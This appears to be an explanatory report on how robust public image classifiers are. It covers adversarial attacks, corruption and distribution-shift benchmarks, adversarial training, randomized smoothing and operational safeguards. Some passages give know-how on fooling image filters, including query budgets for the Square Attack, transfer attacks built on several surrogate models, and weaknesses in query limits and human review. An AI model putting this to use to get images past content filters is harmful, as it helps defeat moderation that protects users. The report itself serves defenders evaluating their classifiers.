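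Access to a classifier's weights matters mainly when the attacker can't send queries. A single picture computed on one surrogate model often fails to fool the target, but the Square Attack, which doesn't use the weights, fooled ResNet-50 on every picture after an average of 73 queries. A "black-box" attack can therefore have a success rate of 5% or 100%, so readers need to know whether the attacker saw the model's scores and how many pictures he could submit.

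The small budget explains part of the low black-box figure. Zhang and colleagues allowed a change of 0.01, which is less than RobustBench allows for ImageNet and about a third of what it allows for CIFAR-10. They didn't vary the attack along with the budget, so their results don't show how much accuracy a stronger search would have removed at 0.01.

Small samples make robustness estimates noisier. In a tutorial, Croce and colleagues attack a robust CIFAR-10 network on 50 pictures with two of AutoAttack's four attacks, and the network still classifies 52% correctly. In the full evaluation, with all four attacks, it classifies 59.53% correctly. Adding attacks can't raise a network's accuracy on the same pictures, so the sample of 50 must have contained a higher share of vulnerable pictures than the full set.

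### Which figure to use

RobustBench's 0% figure is the appropriate estimate of how a public classifier, used unchanged, would fare against a skilled attacker. Anyone can download the weights, and the permitted changes to an image are small enough that a moderator would probably not notice them. The same estimate is prudent for a fine-tuned model if the attacker might obtain its weights.

If an operator keeps a classifier's weights private but returns its scores, the Square Attack is a better guide to the risk than SecurityNet's black-box results. SecurityNet's loss of under 5 points applies only to an attacker who has one weak surrogate, takes one step and submits one picture. Even to prepare for an attacker who makes no queries, the operator should test with changes computed on several models at once, which is how Eddoubi and colleagues fooled detectors they had left out of the computation.

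The study by Zimmerli and colleagues is more relevant to attacks by fraudsters who don't compute anything. An operator should look at the most successful change that doesn't fool people, and ignore the average. The study can also help a developer choose between two public models if the concern is covered or recoloured pictures. It doesn't show which model would better withstand PGD, and Zimmerli and colleagues say their trends still need to be tested on gradient attacks.

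None of these studies measures the share of all public classifiers that an attacker could fool. They cover well-known networks or models from research and software libraries, while much of Hugging Face consists of little-used uploads. For ordinary classifiers without a defence, the share is probably close to 100% if the attacker has the weights and a budget of 8/255. The 40% figure from the 2023 test of public repositories is compatible with that estimate because it counts failed tests, and the attacks were probably milder.

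## How public classifiers fare when images are rotated, blurred or drawn from new sources

Someone may be able to get a picture past a filter without an attack program, by turning it on its side, blurring it or shrinking it. These changes require no model weights, surrogate model or test queries, and fraudsters have cropped and blurred phishing pages to confuse a detector. Such changes also happen by accident, when a camera shakes or somebody scans a page at an angle, which gives operators a second reason to test for them.

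*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) measures a classifier's average accuracy over many image changes that nobody tailored to the model. The average suits ordinary users, whose pictures may undergo any of these changes, whereas an attacker would pick the one that works best. Untailored changes can defeat even a commercial service. The paper cites a 2017 experiment in which Hosseini and colleagues made Google's Cloud Vision API, an image-recognition service, misclassify pictures by adding impulse noise, which scatters coloured specks over an image.

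### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

ImageNet-C, the test set that Hendrycks and Dietterich built, was for years the standard test of resistance to common corruptions. They took the 50,000 pictures that researchers use to test ImageNet classifiers and wrote a program that damages them in 15 ways:

- Noise: Gaussian noise (as in poor light), shot noise and impulse noise
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
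- Weather: snow, frost, fog and changed brightness
- Digital: changed contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption has five levels of severity, which makes 75 damaged versions of every picture, or 3.75 million pictures in all. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage developers from training on these corruptions, because a model should be able to handle damage that was absent from its training data.

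Fog hides an object more than a change in brightness does, so a plain average would mix hard and easy tests. They therefore divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. For corruption c, the corruption error is

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

where E(s, c) is the share of pictures the model gets wrong at severity s, and the sums run over the five severities. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 results. Here is the calculation for an invented classifier and just two corruptions, with invented figures for AlexNet too:

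| Corruption | Classifier's errors at severities 1 to 5 | AlexNet's errors | Sums | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 30, 35, 40, 45, 50% | 60, 70, 80, 92, 98% | 200 / 400 | 50% |
| Blur | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80% | 65, 70, 75, 80, 85% | 300 / 375 | 80% |

The classifier got 50% of the corrupted images wrong, and its mean corruption error (mCE) is 65%. The mCE compares the classifier's errors with AlexNet's, so it isn't the percentage of images the classifier got wrong.

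A classifier can also get a low mCE just by doing well on clean pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich check for this with a relative version, which first subtracts each model's error on clean pictures. If the invented classifier gets 25% of clean pictures wrong and AlexNet 45%, the relative errors are 75/175, or 43%, for fog and 175/150, or 117%, for blur. Blur lowers this classifier's accuracy more than AlexNet's, even though the classifier still makes fewer mistakes.

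In 2019, ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7%, better than AlexNet's, but nearly all the improvement came from higher accuracy on clean pictures. Its relative mCE was 105%, which means that corruptions reduced its accuracy slightly more than they reduced AlexNet's.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also made short sequences in which a picture changes slightly from one frame to the next. In the sequences that changed the picture's scale, ResNet-18 gave a different top label in 15.6% of the steps between neighbouring frames. Each sequence has at least 30 steps, so the label changed nearly five times per picture on average. ResNet-18 had labelled some of those pictures wrongly to begin with.

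### Recent scores and a harder test

Models have improved a great deal on ImageNet-C since then. *DINOv3* (2025) reports a score of 19.6 for its model of the same name, which has 7 billion weights. The score is presumably an mCE, which would mean the model makes about a fifth as many errors as AlexNet. The older DINOv2 scored 24.1 in the same comparison, and Franca, the weakest of the nine models tested, scored 40.0. These models took larger images than networks usually did in 2019, which may explain part of the improvement.

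Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that ImageNet-C no longer tests models on unfamiliar corruptions. The networks of 2019 had learned from ImageNet's fairly clean photographs, while many newer ones learn from billions of web images, where blur and compression are common. Li and colleagues easily found pictures resembling the ImageNet-C corruptions in LAION, a large public collection of web images. A good score on ImageNet-C could therefore mean that a model handles unfamiliar corruptions well, or only that it saw similar ones in training.

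They designed six stranger distortions for their own test. Each comes in five strengths, from nearly harmless to so strong that people or a typical model could only guess. The task is easier than ImageNet's in one respect, since the model only has to choose among 16 broad classes such as "bird" or "boat". One very large model, trained on LAION pictures and captions, classified 99.8% of the undistorted pictures correctly but had trouble with most of the distortions. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned it on other pictures with the same six distortions:

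| Distortion | Accuracy before | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Patches of other images stuck over the picture | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| A mosaic of small pictures in similar colours | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Bent vertical lines in place of the original detail | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Overlapping geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Shifted strips and colours, as on a faulty screen | 69.8% | 96.8% |
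| A checkerboard of light and dark squares | 88.2% | 97.8% |

The gains show that the distorted images still contained enough information to identify the object. They also support the point about familiarity, because a model can go from poor to good on a distortion just by training on it.

Li and colleagues gave the same task to 19 people in a laboratory. The best model clearly beat the best person on the stickers, shapes and checkerboard, and the two were roughly level on the other three, though people did better than every model on the strongest vertical lines. A few years earlier, people did far better than models on damaged pictures. But these participants had only 2.5 seconds per picture, and a moderator could take longer.

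### Rotation, zoom and the pass mark

Most people who download a classifier don't pick the largest one. Maheshwari (2022), in *Performance degradation of ImageNet trained models by simple image transformations*, tested four ordinary networks, two ResNets and two vision transformers, with weights that anyone can download. He altered all 50,000 test pictures in one simple way at a time and measured how many percentage points of accuracy each network lost. Results for three of the four:

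| Change | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 76.1% | 78.3% | 76.6% |
| Left-right mirror image | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Zoom in by 20% | −1.5 | −1.3 | −0.8 |
| Rotate by 10° | −1.6 | −1.2 | −2.1 |
| Cover a rectangle half as high and wide as the picture | −9.7 | −8.3 | −9.4 |
| Rotate by 45° | −15.3 | −12.4 | −16.7 |
| Shrink to half size | −16.6 | −13.9 | −17.7 |
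| Turn upside down | −24.6 | −24.2 | −29.6 |
| Rotate by 90° | −26.4 | −24.9 | −30.0 |

A rotation of 10° or a zoom of 20% lowers ResNet-152's accuracy by a little over a percentage point. Maheshwari wanted to put small improvements in perspective, since researchers often publish methods that raise accuracy by less than that. Larger changes matter more to an operator, because a person can still recognise most objects in a picture turned by 90° and can turn it back with a phone. If an attacker could choose the most effective of Maheshwari's nine rotations for each picture, ResNet-152 would classify at most 53.4% correctly, and the attacker would change the label of at least 32% of the pictures it had originally classified correctly.

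Losses of a point or so may seem hard to reconcile with the 2023 survey in which the median classifier failed 38% of simple transformation tests. The difference lies in the counting. Maheshwari ran 71 tests on ResNet-152, if one counts each change at each strength separately, and the share it fails depends on the pass mark:

| Loss allowed before the test counts as failed | Tests failed out of 71 | Test failure rate |
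|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 53 | 75% |
| 5 points | 30 | 42% |
| 5.3 points | 27 | 38% |
| 10 points | 22 | 31% |
| 30 points | 6 | 8% |

The 38% in the middle of the table matches Robust Intelligence's figure only by coincidence, because that figure came from different tests on different models. But the table shows that an ordinary, accurate network can fail that often without being unusually fragile. The failure rate depends just as much on the choice of tests. A "flip" could mean mirroring the image, which hardly affects ResNet-152, or turning it upside down, which lowers the model's accuracy by 24 points.

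### New photographs

A classifier can also fail on a good, unaltered photograph because it comes from a different source, a problem called distribution shift. Recht and colleagues tested for this in 2019 by assembling ImageNet-V2, a second set of test pictures for ImageNet's categories. If developers had tuned their models too closely to the original test pictures, accuracy should fall on the new ones. ObjectNet, also from 2019, is harder because its makers randomly varied the objects' background, rotation and viewpoint. A test set from 2023 uses photographs taken by blind people, who can't see whether an object is in focus or partly outside the frame.

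A model's accuracy on the original pictures partly predicts its accuracy on new ones. In 2020, researchers who compared 204 models in 213 test settings therefore looked at "effective robustness", which is how far a model's accuracy on new pictures exceeds what its ordinary accuracy predicts. If models with 75% accuracy on ImageNet usually get 63% on a new collection and one of them gets 66%, its effective robustness is 3 percentage points. The researchers called robustness on real data a clear challenge for future work and expected diminishing returns from larger training sets.

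The newer figures in *DINOv3* show how far models have come. For each model, its developers trained a new final layer on ImageNet and then used other collections for testing. Five of the nine models:

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-C (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEcore | 89.3% | 81.6% | 80.2% | 22.7 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 81.4% | 79.0% | 19.6 |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9% | 79.3% | 71.9% | 33.0 |
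| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 79.5% | 66.4% | 24.1 |
| Franca | 84.8% | 75.3% | 54.5% | 40.0 |

Every model scores at least 7 points lower on ImageNet-V2 than on ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changes. The gaps between models are much wider on ObjectNet, where Franca trails PEcore by almost 26 points, compared with 4.5 on ImageNet. DINOv3 scores nearly 13 points higher than DINOv2 on ObjectNet, so models have since improved greatly on at least some real photographs.

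How well a classifier handles corrupted images only partly predicts how well it handles new photographs. DINOv2 has a much better ImageNet-C score than EVA-CLIP, but EVA-CLIP is 5.5 points more accurate on ObjectNet. Operators whose users will send photographs from unfamiliar places should therefore test with such photographs rather than rely on old ones with added blur and noise.

### Nine qualities of 326 public models

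The broadest comparison is *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), which measured nine qualities of 326 publicly available ImageNet classifiers. Three of these are robustness to attacks (FGSM and a ten-step PGD), to the corruptions of ImageNet-C, and to other styles of picture, such as sketches and silhouettes. The other six are accuracy, calibration, balance between classes, attention to the object instead of the background, reliance on shape instead of texture, and size. The researchers divide each robustness result by clean accuracy, so a model that classifies 80% of clean pictures correctly and 40% of damaged ones scores 50%.

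Most of these qualities improve together. More accurate models tended to resist the attacks better, cope better with other styles of picture, and have smaller differences between their best and worst classes. Hesse and colleagues use this class balance as their measure of fairness. The measure is narrow, because a classifier that recognises every breed of dog equally well could still treat groups of people differently.

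Calibration is harder to predict. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the labels it scores at 80% are correct. An operator who blocks pictures above a fixed score relies on good calibration. Corruption robustness had no significant correlation with calibration, so a model that withstands blur may still be overconfident. The evidence on accuracy is inconsistent. Hesse and colleagues report that more accurate models were significantly better calibrated, but elsewhere they omit accuracy from a list of qualities that correlate with calibration.

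They also compared training methods, each time with ordinary training on labelled pictures. The robustness figures are the shares of clean accuracy that remained:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM and PGD | Under corruptions | Other styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised, then fine-tuned throughout | 81% → 84% | 16% → 24% | 67% → 73% | 58% → 73% |
| Self-supervised, with only a new final layer | 81% → 75% | 20% → 10% | 66% → 61% | 58% → 59% |
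| Part labelled, part unlabelled pictures | 80% → 82% | 13% → 20% | 58% → 45% | 59% → 59% |
| Pictures with text | 81% → 74% | 18% → 10% | 62% → 60% | 56% → 100% |
| Adversarial training | 82% → 74% | 12% → 52% | 66% → 62% | 60% → 63% |
| A1, a long training recipe | 79% → 80% | 12% → 47% | 50% → 6% | 52% → 31% |

Self-supervised models first learn from pictures without labels. Fine-tuning the whole network on ImageNet afterwards improved most qualities, though the gain against corruptions was not statistically significant. Training only a new final layer gave worse results than ordinary training in most respects. Models trained on pictures with text did just as well on sketches and silhouettes as on photographs, but they were less accurate on clean photographs and much worse calibrated. Their accuracy was lower partly because they had to match pictures to category names without any training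 on ImageNet's labels.

Hesse and colleagues combine the nine qualities into one score that measures how far a model is above or below average. The top five models were all trained partly on unlabelled images, and EVA02-B/14 ranked first. Two of the most popular networks did much worse, with ViT-B/16 in 124th place and ResNet-50 in 214th. But the ranking depends on the weight given to each quality and on the attacks used. When the researchers replaced FGSM and PGD with AutoAttack, adversarially trained models took all top five places.

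In the last row of the table, resistance to attack seems to have almost quadrupled with the A1 recipe, but against AutoAttack it rose only from 3% to 5%. Adversarially trained models did better against AutoAttack than against FGSM and PGD, so AutoAttack probably had a smaller budget here. The A1 models therefore appear to hinder weak attacks without being much harder to fool.

The models' corruption score of 6% is also strange. It implies that they classified only about one in twenty of the damaged pictures correctly, although ImageNet-C includes mild damage that ordinary networks mostly withstand. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the long training made the models fit their training pictures too closely. A fault in how the test program prepared the pictures could also have caused the low score, and should be ruled out before blaming the training recipe.

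### Whether success on corruptions predicts success against attacks

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that errors under random noise and adversarial examples are two signs of the same underlying weakness. If random changes to an image sometimes produce an error, some nearby images must be misclassified, and an attacker can search for the nearest one. On this view, a model that improves against attacks should also improve against corruptions. Operators might then be able to use a corruption test in place of an attack, which would save them a good deal of work.

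Experiments have not consistently supported this. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) found that ordinary adversarial training in the ℓ∞ norm can strongly reduce resistance to common corruptions, especially fog and changed contrast. Two earlier studies had reported the opposite on smaller images. The type of corruption may explain part of the disagreement. Fog and low contrast alter large areas of an image in a coordinated way, while random noise changes each pixel independently, so an argument about noise need not apply to them.

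Hesse and colleagues found that adversarially trained models kept 62% of their accuracy on corrupted images and ordinary models kept 66%, a difference that was not significant. But the adversarially trained models were less accurate to begin with. Multiplying each group's average starting accuracy by the average share it kept gives the accuracy an operator would notice on corrupted images, roughly 46% for adversarially trained models and 54% for ordinary ones.

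Hesse and colleagues also looked for a correlation across models, and the answer depended on which ones they included:

| Models | Correlation between resistance to attacks and to corruptions |
|---|---|
| All 326 | Not significant (p = 0.84) |
| A smaller group, similar to that of an earlier study | 0.65 |
| Convolutional networks, such as ResNet | Negative |
| Transformers, such as ViT | Positive |

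The negative result for convolutional networks appeared only among those trained on the standard ImageNet collection of about 1.2 million pictures, not among those trained on a larger version. The A1 models and two related groups, up to 57 networks in all, may have strongly influenced this result. They score high under FGSM and PGD but extremely low under corruptions, which lowers the correlation. If a fault in the test caused the low scores, the true correlation across all 326 models could be higher than it appears.

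Even with a correlation of 0.65, an operator would still need to run the attack, because a model that does better than others on both tests can still do poorly on one of them. EVA02-B/14 kept 81% of its accuracy under corruptions but only 21% under FGSM and PGD. When Hesse and colleagues switched to AutoAttack, nearly all the models without a defence against attacks fell below 10% accuracy, regardless of their corruption scores.

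## What makes a public classifier harder to fool, and what it costs

A classifier can score well on corrupted pictures and still be vulnerable to a computed attack, so a developer who wants protection from such attacks has to train for it. The standard method is adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked pictures with their correct labels. The leading networks on RobustBench were all trained this way or built on a network that was.

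### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low loss on the training pictures as they are. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss low even after an attacker has done his worst within the budget. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write this goal as a min-max problem:

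min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights and E for the average over all training pictures x with their labels y. The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the permitted change δ that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, which looks for weights that make this highest loss as small as possible. Take two invented sets of weights and one picture of a cat:

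| Weights | Loss on clean picture | Probability of "cat" | Highest loss within the budget | Probability of "cat" under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 82% | 3.0 | 5% |
| B | 0.4 | 67% | 0.9 | 41% |

Ordinary training prefers A and adversarial training prefers B, although B is less sure of the clean picture.

In practice the developer alternates between attacking and training:

1. He takes a batch of training pictures and adds a small random change to each.
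2. He runs PGD against the current weights. Bartoldson and colleagues took ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.
3. He adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked pictures.
4. He takes the next batch and computes new changes, because the old ones were aimed at weights that he has since altered.

PGD may not find the highest loss, so the developer still has to test the finished model with stronger attacks. Bartoldson and colleagues also used TRADES, a loss that combines results on clean and attacked pictures, with weights the developer chooses.

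### Progress on RobustBench

On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the best robust accuracy has risen by almost 30 percentage points since the network of Mądry and colleagues. Five entries from RobustBench show the progress:

| Year | Network | Extra training pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 (Mądry and colleagues) | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
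| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | Unlabelled pictures | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | Additional pictures | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The last of these still led the ranking in April 2026, but attacks change its label for about 21% of the small pictures that it first classifies correctly.

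Much of the gain came from extra data. RobustBench lists two versions of the 2020 network, and the one trained without additional pictures has a robust accuracy of 57.14%, almost 9 points lower than the other. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, so Bartoldson and colleagues used image generators to make 6,000 times as many. Their employer, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), explains that a trained model may recognize horses and still fail when the pixels change slightly, because it was trained on a limited set of horses.

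Classifiers are easier to fool on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the top model on RobustBench classifies 75.22% of clean pictures correctly and 42.66% under attack.

For ImageNet at 4/255, the best model in the RobustBench table, which Croce and colleagues publish with their software, is a Swin-L, a large transformer with 78.62% clean and 59.68% robust accuracy. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a higher robust accuracy, 71.0%, for AdvXL, a model with about a billion weights trained on more than a billion web images. Its developers ran AutoAttack on 5,000 ImageNet pictures, as RobustBench does, but AdvXL is not in the table, so the 71.0% is the developers' own result.

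### A predicted ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know how far more computing power could take adversarial training. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality. They then fitted formulas to the results. For synthetic pictures as good as real ones, the simplest is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

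where L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training pictures. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated. A bigger network shrinks the first term and more pictures shrink the second, but E remains however large both become. Worse synthetic pictures raise the loss that remains. With perfect ones, the researchers estimated E at 0.48 to 0.52, depending on the formula, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

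The formulas helped improve networks of a size that developers can afford. They indicated that the previous record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same training budget to train a network with 79 million weights on more images, and robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. A smaller network also runs faster. The formulas predict that a developer could use a network half the best size for a given budget, without losing robustness, by spending about 10% more on training.

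The 90% ceiling is much less certain. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of the time. Their best network took a little over 10²¹, so the estimate extrapolates by a factor of nearly a billion from one family of networks and one dataset of tiny pictures. The nearer-term conclusion is safer: more computing power alone won't close the gap on CIFAR-10 at any realistic price. On ImageNet, increasing scale still brought large gains in 2024, when AdvXL beat the earlier record by 11.4 points.

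### Attacks that fool people too

Some of the remaining errors may occur because the attack changes what a picture appears to show. AutoAttack fooled Bartoldson and colleagues' best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the altered versions of these pictures. The researchers counted an altered picture as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 were invalid. Most of these no longer showed any clear object, but 39% looked like a different object. One picture of a horse had come to resemble a dog, and people confidently made the same mistake as the network.

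Adversarial training makes the network less sensitive to faint patterns that people don't notice, so the attacker also has to change features that people rely on. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a finding by Gaziv and colleagues that altered pictures fool people more easily if the attacker computed them on a robust network. People are also easier to fool on CIFAR-10, because its pictures are only 32 pixels wide and show little detail.

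A person would no longer give the 727 pictures their original labels, so they are not adversarial examples in the narrow sense. Excluding them raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated average human accuracy on all 10,000 attacked pictures at 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The match is weaker evidence than it looks. They assumed that people would correctly classify all 7,371 pictures that the network got right. The attack was also aimed at the network, and one aimed at people might have lowered their accuracy further. On the other hand, the attack explains only part of the human shortfall, because the three people tested also made mistakes on the unaltered originals. Their accuracy on the attacked pictures that the network got wrong works out at about 64%, which was 25% lower than on the originals, so they must have got more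 than a tenth of the originals wrong.

### Randomized smoothing

Adversarial training offers no guarantee, because a better attack may always turn up. Randomized smoothing does offer one. The operator makes many copies of a picture, adds fresh random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the leading label wins a share p₁ of the noisy copies and the runner-up a share p₂, no change with an ℓ2 size below

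R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a position on the bell curve. It is 1.28 for 0.9, because 90% of a bell curve lies below 1.28 standard deviations, and −1.28 for 0.1. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "fox", the certified radius is

0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

The formula works because a change to the picture moves every noisy copy by the same distance. At worst, the copies move straight towards the region that the classifier labels "fox". A change of size 0.3 is 0.6 standard deviations, so it can lower the share of copies labelled "cat" from the 1.28 position to no less than the 0.68 position, which is 75%. A change of size 0.64 could lower that share to 50%, where the guarantee ends. The guarantee holds regardless of how the attacker found the change or how the network works inside.

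Unfortunately, 0.64 is small for a large picture. If an attacker changes all 150,528 colour values of a 224 by 224 picture by 4/255, the ℓ2 length of the change is

√150,528 × 4/255 ≈ 6.1

This is more than nine times the certified radius. The guarantee would cover a change of only about 0.4 steps in every value, which is too small for an image file to store. The attack could still fail, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will.

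More noise extends the radius, but with the same shares σ would have to be about 4.7, almost five times the distance from black to white. Hardly any classifier could recognise an object through that much noise. Higher agreement among the copies also extends the radius, but only up to a point, because the operator has to estimate the shares from a sample. If every copy is classified as "cat" and the operator wants to be 99.9% sure of the guarantee, then with σ = 0.5, 1,000 copies certify a radius of about 1.2, and 100,000 copies about 1.9.

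RobustBench excludes defences that give random answers, but Croce and colleagues accept that random defences with provable guarantees can improve robustness. They give the example of randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues established in 2019.

### What robustness costs

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean pictures. The loss depends heavily on the task and on how much data the developer has, as two networks from the RobustBench tables show:

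| Network | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, defended | Robust accuracy, defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10, with 20 million synthetic pictures | 94.78% | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.52% | 64.02% | 34.96% |

*EasyRobust* reports nearly the same result for its own adversarially trained ResNet-50, with 65.1% clean and 34.9% robust accuracy.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how many pictures come from attackers. The undefended ResNet-50 gets every attacked picture wrong but is right more often on the rest. If q is the share of attacked pictures, the two versions make equally many mistakes when

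12.5 × (1 − q) = 34.96 × q

which gives q ≈ 26%. Few operators face that many attacks, so most would get more correct labels from the undefended network. But one explicit picture that slips past a filter may matter far more than an ordinary mistake. If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as another error, the defended network becomes the better choice once 0.36% of the pictures are attacks.

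A developer can recover some clean accuracy by combining a robust network with an ordinary one. On CIFAR-100, a combination called MixedNUTS classifies 83.08% of clean pictures correctly, almost 8 points more than the most robust network, while its robust accuracy is less than a point lower. The operator must run two networks on every picture. Smoothing with 1,000 copies is far slower than that, because each copy needs its own prediction.

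Training against attacks also takes much more computation. Bartoldson and colleagues say a ten-step attack makes each training step take nine times as much computation as usual, and the AdvXL study cites a range of 3 to 30 times for the whole process. AdvXL saved computation by training mostly on shrunken pictures with a one-step attack, then briefly on full-size pictures with a three-step attack. In a trial on a smaller model, shrinking the pictures cut computation by three quarters and lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points and robust accuracy by 2 points.

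#### Changes outside the training budget

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change the developer trained on. For example, the network that Scionis and colleagues found strong under ℓ∞ was weak under ℓ1. Croce and colleagues found a similar weakness when they tested four CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 pictures with the heaviest fog. The undefended network classified 74.4% correctly, while the three robust ones classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly.

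Croce and colleagues also report that adversarial training helps on average across all the CIFAR-10 corruptions. In their ImageNet table, however, an adversarially trained WideResNet-50-2 has 36.09% accuracy on corrupted pictures, compared with 39.48% for an ordinary ResNet-50. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, which appears to be a shorter account of Zimmerli and colleagues' study, reports that adversarial fine-tuning helped ResNet-50 networks handle changes in structure but not in colour.

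Better design can help protect a classifier against kinds of attack it wasn't trained on. Singh, Croce and Hein took several ImageNet networks whose first stage cuts the picture into patches and replaced that stage with a few convolutional layers. This improved resistance to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, although the networks were trained only against ℓ∞ attacks. AdvXL was also trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, and it beat earlier ℓ∞-trained models by about 14 points under ℓ2 attacks and 13 under ℓ1 attacks.

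### Robust networks still don't see categories as people do

If robust networks rely on features that people also use, they might sort pictures as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested this with four robust ImageNet networks. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the networks confidently disagreed, for example when one answered "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture.

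On pictures designed to make two networks disagree, each of the four networks agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The majority of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Because the two networks in a pair always gave opposite answers, every human choice matched exactly one of them, and the average over the four networks had to be 50%. The finding is that no network agreed with people much more often than the others did. If one had sorted pictures as people do, it would have scored about 86%, and the others would have averaged below 50%.

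The results for 17 other robust networks avoid this problem because Reznik and colleagues hadn't used those networks to make the pictures. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, compared with 81.3% agreement between people. Networks with higher robust accuracy agreed with people no more often than the rest. Similarly, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) found that resistance to AutoAttack correlated only weakly with average similarity to biological vision across 144 models, although a few individual measures of similarity predicted resistance well.

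Reznik and colleagues didn't test ordinary networks, so their results don't show that adversarial training makes networks label pictures less like people do. They cite an earlier experiment on small pictures in which people mostly agreed with the robust network when it and an ordinary one gave different labels. The pictures that Reznik and colleagues generated also lie far outside a budget of 4/255. Adversarial training directly controls a network's behavior only close to real photographs, so a fraudster who isn't limited to small changes may still find pictures that a person and a robust network label differently.

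### Safeguards around the classifier

An operator can also leave the classifier unchanged and make the system around it harder to exploit. How well this works depends on what the attacker knows and whether they can also attack the safeguard.

**Input processing.** The operator can compress, shrink or clean up a picture before classifying it, to try to destroy the perturbation. *EasyRobust* describes such purification as one of the two main ideas for defending against attacks, along with adversarial training. JPEG compression only partly undid the attack by Eddoubi and colleagues on detectors of AI-generated images. An attacker who knows the processing can account for it when computing the perturbation, as Athalye and colleagues did with rounding.

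**Detection of altered pictures.** A program that flags altered pictures is itself a classifier, so an attacker with a copy can lower the detector's score and change the picture's label at the same time. False alarms are also a problem, as they are for backdoor detectors. If 100 out of a million uploads are attacks, a detector that catches 90% of them and flags 1% of the other pictures raises about 10,000 false alarms. That may be acceptable if a flag triggers a second automatic check, but not if it blocks the user.

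A query limit helps only if the attacker can't search on a downloaded copy of the classifier, and even then it has to be very low. The Square Attack needed a median of 11 queries to fool ResNet-50, so a limit of 20 per picture would still have let it succeed more than half the time, at least with the fairly large pixel changes allowed in that test.

**Human review.** Reviewers are a strong check on an upload filter, because an explicit photograph still looks explicit after a small perturbation. They are much less help in judging whether a photograph is genuine, because the evidence may be invisible. The weak point is usually the choice of pictures to review. Analysts who see only uncertain cases, like the phishing detector's analysts, miss the classifier's confident mistakes. The operator can also send them a random sample of confident decisions, but the sample will probably not include an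 attack that uses a single picture.

**A second signal.** The most useful addition is evidence that the attacker can't change by altering the picture. A phishing detector can check the web address, and a newsroom can look for the photographer. If a classifier and an independent check each miss 10% of attacks, together they miss 1%. A second image classifier helps less because attacks that fool one model often fool another, and in the worst case the pair still misses 10%. Independent checks also fail if the attacker prepares for each of them, as did the New Jersey man whose forged licences passed ID.me's verification.

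### Availability and use of robust models

A developer who wants a robust network can use Croce and colleagues' software to load any of dozens with a single line of code instead of training one from scratch. These networks use the categories of CIFAR or ImageNet, so the operator of an upload filter would have to fine-tune one on his own pictures. *EasyRobust* recommends starting from a robust model to reduce the cost of training. The operator should still attack the model during fine-tuning, because ordinary fine-tuning optimizes only accuracy on unaltered images and may undo some of the protection.

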